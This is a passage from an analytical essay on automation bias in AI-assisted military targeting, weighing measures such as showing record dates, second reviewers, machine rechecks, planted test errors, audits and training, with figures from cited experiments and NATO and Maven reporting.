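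| Logs and audits | Both | Only if an audit reaches the record in time |
| Training | Both | Only if she has practised checking old records |

Several of these measures also appear in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that the University of Southern Denmark published in January. It draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people, including Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven. The toolkit groups their advice under nine stages of a system's life and sensibly recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher. Since it collects experience and opinion, it is more useful as a list of measures to try than as evidence that they work.

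### Recording one's own judgement first

One measure is to have officers study the evidence and write down their answer before the software shows its recommendation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) call this "cognitive forcing" and cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who reported that it can reduce over-reliance.

In some of the experiments described earlier, participants answered before seeing the advice, with mixed results. The pathologists and the West Point cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer, but random advice from a robot easily swayed people who were identifying enemies in a simulation. To measure how much answering first helps, researchers need a comparison group that sees the advice from the start.

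Having an officer write down her own answer before she sees the software's might not save a clinic that a 2018 record lists as a barracks. If she starts from that record, she will write "barracks". The software's agreement will then make her surer, although both answers come from the same record. She needs a recent picture or a public map when she writes her first answer.

This measure takes as much time as doing the job without software. If an unaided assessment takes three minutes, sixty recommendations an hour require three officers. But it lets the headquarters count how often officers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

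### Showing the source and date

The officer could reject the clinic in seconds if the screen showed "last checked December 2018". The date has to be when somebody last looked at the building. If a clerk moved the record to a new database in 2025, the software may display 2025 instead.

Warren and colleagues tested how people use evidence when it is easily accessible. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Participants had five minutes per claim and could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same screen.

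Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies, where people had to follow a link to another site, only 10% to 28% followed it. A date on the first screen is therefore likely to get more attention than one in a linked file.

Even so, participants accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, along with 73.4% of the right ones. The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because everyone had them. It also tested the content of documents rather than their dates, and participants couldn't see who had written them. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents that contained statistics. An officer could make the same mistake with a target record that gives the building's position to the nearest metre.

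An officer can read a record's date almost instantly, but rechecking an old record can take much longer. If 30 of the 60 recommendations in an hour have old records and each takes ten minutes to recheck, the headquarters needs five officers for rechecking alone. It could start with recommendations about buildings, because buildings will not move in the meantime.

### Showing confidence

The AI in the same experiment also displayed how certain it was. Participants accepted 62.6% of its verdicts when the certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. But the researchers had picked the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often in both cases, so its certainty was no guide to whether a verdict was correct.

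A low score therefore makes people more careful, which helps only if low-scoring outputs are wrong more often. The detector might show 91% for the clinic, and that could be a good estimate of how likely such a building is to have been built as a barracks. The AutoPractices Project warns about outputs that are technically correct but inappropriate in their context.

The headquarters could lower the score as the record ages. If 3% of barracks change use each year, about 78% are still barracks after eight years (0.97 to the power of 8), and the 91% becomes 71%. The officer can read the new score at a glance. It is harder to find out whether the true rate is 3%, because somebody has to recheck a large sample of old records and count how many are wrong.

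### Explanations

Showing people the software's written reasons can make over-trust worse. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues gave people either the AI's label alone or the label with a written explanation. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| | Label only | Label and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors who followed a wrong label | 66% | 75% |
| Public who followed a wrong label | 76% | 80% |
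| Tutors who rejected a right label | 21% | 16% |
| Public who rejected a right label | 13% | 12% |
| Average time per item | 6 to 7 seconds | 10 to 12 seconds |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Over 100 items, a tutor with explanations would accept about two more wrong labels and reject about four fewer right ones. That is a small gain if both mistakes matter equally, and the change in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. If accepting a wrong label were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as approving a wrongful strike might be, the explanations would do more harm than good. Highlighting the relevant words instead of giving reasons had no clear effect on either mistake and took just as long.

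Warren and colleagues did not find that explanations increased over-trust. Participants accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts when the AI justified its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty and 35.5% when it explained nothing, differences small enough to be due to chance. Access to the documents containing the evidence may have protected them from over-trust. But some people apparently read the explanation instead of the documents, since 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

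For the clinic, the software might write that the building has a long roof and a perimeter wall and matches a barracks in the database. This would all be true but would not concern the building's use in 2026. A better explanation would state the weakest point: "The only evidence of military use dates from December 2018." Designers would have to keep it that short, because some participants found the AI's longer explanations of its uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

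### A second reviewer

A second officer can catch what the first one missed, but not if both look at the same record. American target reviews illustrate this difficulty. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes.

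That order is wrong for an outdated record, because a reviewer who sees only the old information has no reason to find it odd and so never asks for the comparison that would reveal the change. It would be better to compare the images for every old record first and then show the reviewer any differences.

Adding a busy second person did not help in the 1999 flight simulator experiment. A headquarters could instead give the second reviewer a separate task, such as spending two minutes looking for evidence that the building is civilian, without telling her what the first officer decided. She would find the clinic on a public map. Checking sixty targets an hour this way would take two more officers, so it may be practical only for buildings.

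### A second machine check

After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

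Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, disputes that staff relied too much on Maven and thinks human error was the likely cause. But he confirmed to CBS News that the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Neither account reports how many outdated records the new functions found or missed, or how many false alarms they raised.

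A check like this could still be very useful, because officers could focus their review on the targets it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels. If the check finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 65 flags. About three-quarters of these are false, but at ten minutes each, officers can review them all in about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 targets.

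The risk is that officers may stop looking at the other 935 targets because the machine found no problem with them, even though four are outdated. They would then over-trust the check instead of the original list.

Whether fewer mistakes get through depends on how much checking people did before. Let *d* be the share of outdated labels that officers used to catch, *m* the share that the machine catches, and *k* the share of the remaining ones that officers still catch. If officers act on every correct flag, the machine check helps when

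*m* + (1 − *m*)*k* > *d*

If officers used to catch half of the 20 outdated labels, ten got through. A machine that catches 80% leaves four, so it helps even if the officers stop checking. A machine that catches 30% leaves 14, which is worse than the original ten if the officers stop checking. If they still catch half of the rest, only seven get through, and the machine helps.

If officers were hardly checking, almost any machine check is an improvement. That may have been the case before Minab, when some staff reportedly expected Maven to find outdated intelligence on its own. The new functions make that expectation more reasonable, which also makes it harder to correct when the functions miss something.

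A check also needs a source independent of the record being checked. A check that compares database entries might find three copies of the clinic's 2018 record and report that they agree. Comparing the 2018 picture with last week's might reveal the gate and the car park, and searching public maps would find the clinic by name. The officer should therefore see what the machine compared, because "No change since the picture of 3 December, public map not searched" is much more informative than a green tick.

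Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. With a 40-hour week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. If the figure is right, a headquarters could spend a few of the saved hours checking a random sample of the targets that the machine passed.

### Planting known errors

A commander can test whether her officers are really checking the AI's recommendations by mixing in some that she knows to be wrong and counting how many of these the officers reject. She cannot learn this from any of the measures described so far.

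Planting errors also gives officers feedback, which they rarely get in war. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, feedback more than halved how often students followed advice that was always wrong. An officer who is told within a minute that she has just approved a clinic as a target will probably check the date on the next record.

Planted errors take little time to review. At one in every 100 recommendations, an officer who reviews 480 in a shift sees about five. But a few tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors she catches. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. If she catches half of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%, but she would need about 42 shifts to see that many. It makes more sense to pool a whole team's results and use them to judge the screen, the pace and the procedure.

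The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because officers who catch every crane lorry may still miss outdated records. The software must block planted targets from reaching a weapon, since the buildings they describe may be real. Starting with exercises is much safer, though officers may be more alert when they know someone is testing them.

### Limits, logs and audits

The AutoPractices Project recommends limiting the overall speed of decisions. Extra time would help the officer find the clinic only if she had something to check, such as a public map. In the tutoring experiment, people who took longer because they had explanations to read were not clearly more accurate.

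Limiting how fast officers work is also the most expensive measure, because doing the same amount of work at a tenth of the pace takes ten times as many officers. The limit should apply to buildings before missile launchers, because launchers may drive away.

Keeping logs adds no work for the officer if the software does it automatically. The toolkit suggests recording data during use, like an airliner's black box, and having independent auditors test the system without relying too much on its seller's claims. For the clinic, the log should show which record the officer opened and for how long. It should also list the radar tracks and alerts that nobody opened, since otherwise an auditor can't find errors of omission.

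An audit can be small. If 3% of the building records that officers approved last month were outdated, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one outdated record. Checking the sample takes 25 hours at 15 minutes per record. The audit comes too late for any building already hit, but if the clinic is still on the list, the headquarters has a good reason to recheck every record of the same age.

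### Training

The toolkit calls for continuous training in questioning the AI's outputs, and for retraining whenever the system changes. Whether this works probably depends on what people practise, since knowledge about AI alone did not clearly help in the earlier experiments.

A drill might save the clinic, though a lecture on automation bias probably would not. Trainees could work through 30 target records on the screen they will use in the headquarters, knowing that some are outdated but not how many. They would learn where to find a record's date, how to open a public map and how often they miss an outdated record.

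A course that shows only good recommendations could do harm. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their AI right on the first five items so that participants would not lose confidence in it, and such a course may well keep trainees from losing confidence in the same way.

### What NATO's courses and exercises measure

NATO is training many people on MSS NATO, but it has published little about how. Staff at NRDC-ITA, the headquarters in Italy that leads NATO's rapidly deployable Allied Reaction Force, finished one such course on 22 January 2026. The headquarters wrote that the course gave its staff "critical skills and shared understanding" (NRDC-ITA, 2026), but it did not say how long the course lasted or whether anyone had to pass a test. The staff then prepared for STEADFAST DART 26, a deployment exercise with about 10,000 people from 11 countries.

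On 13 January the Joint Warfare Centre held a demonstration of the system for the teams that write its exercises. The same month, Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation gave the centre responsibility for introducing AI into NATO's training, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026). The project will use software to write the list of events and incidents that staff face in an exercise. The centre expects this to make exercises more realistic and reduce the work of preparing them.

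The NATO Joint Warfare Centre says in its account of STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 that it is using exercises to refine tools that measure how a crisis escalates, so it clearly can collect data during an exercise. Forces News called the November wargaming experiment at Oxford Brookes University the first of its kind for the Alliance.

No published account of these courses and exercises includes figures on how often staff accepted wrong advice. NATO may have such figures and keep them secret, since an opponent could use them to learn which mistakes NATO officers tend to miss. If it doesn't have them, it could collect them fairly easily. Exercise writers know what is really in each building, so they could add some eight-year-old records to the list of incidents and count how often staff accept them.

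With 200 officers and five planted records each, the centre would have 1,000 results, enough to estimate to within about three percentage points how often staff accept wrong recommendations. The margin would be somewhat wider because one officer's five answers tend to resemble each other. As a control group, half of the officers should see the same records without a recommendation.

The results would also help Colonel David with the reluctant officers of the "frozen middle". He told Forces News that their thinking was understandable but "dangerous". Some may be rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement, and others may have noticed mistakes that keener users miss. NATO can't tell which until it counts the right and wrong recommendations that reluctant and keener users each accept.
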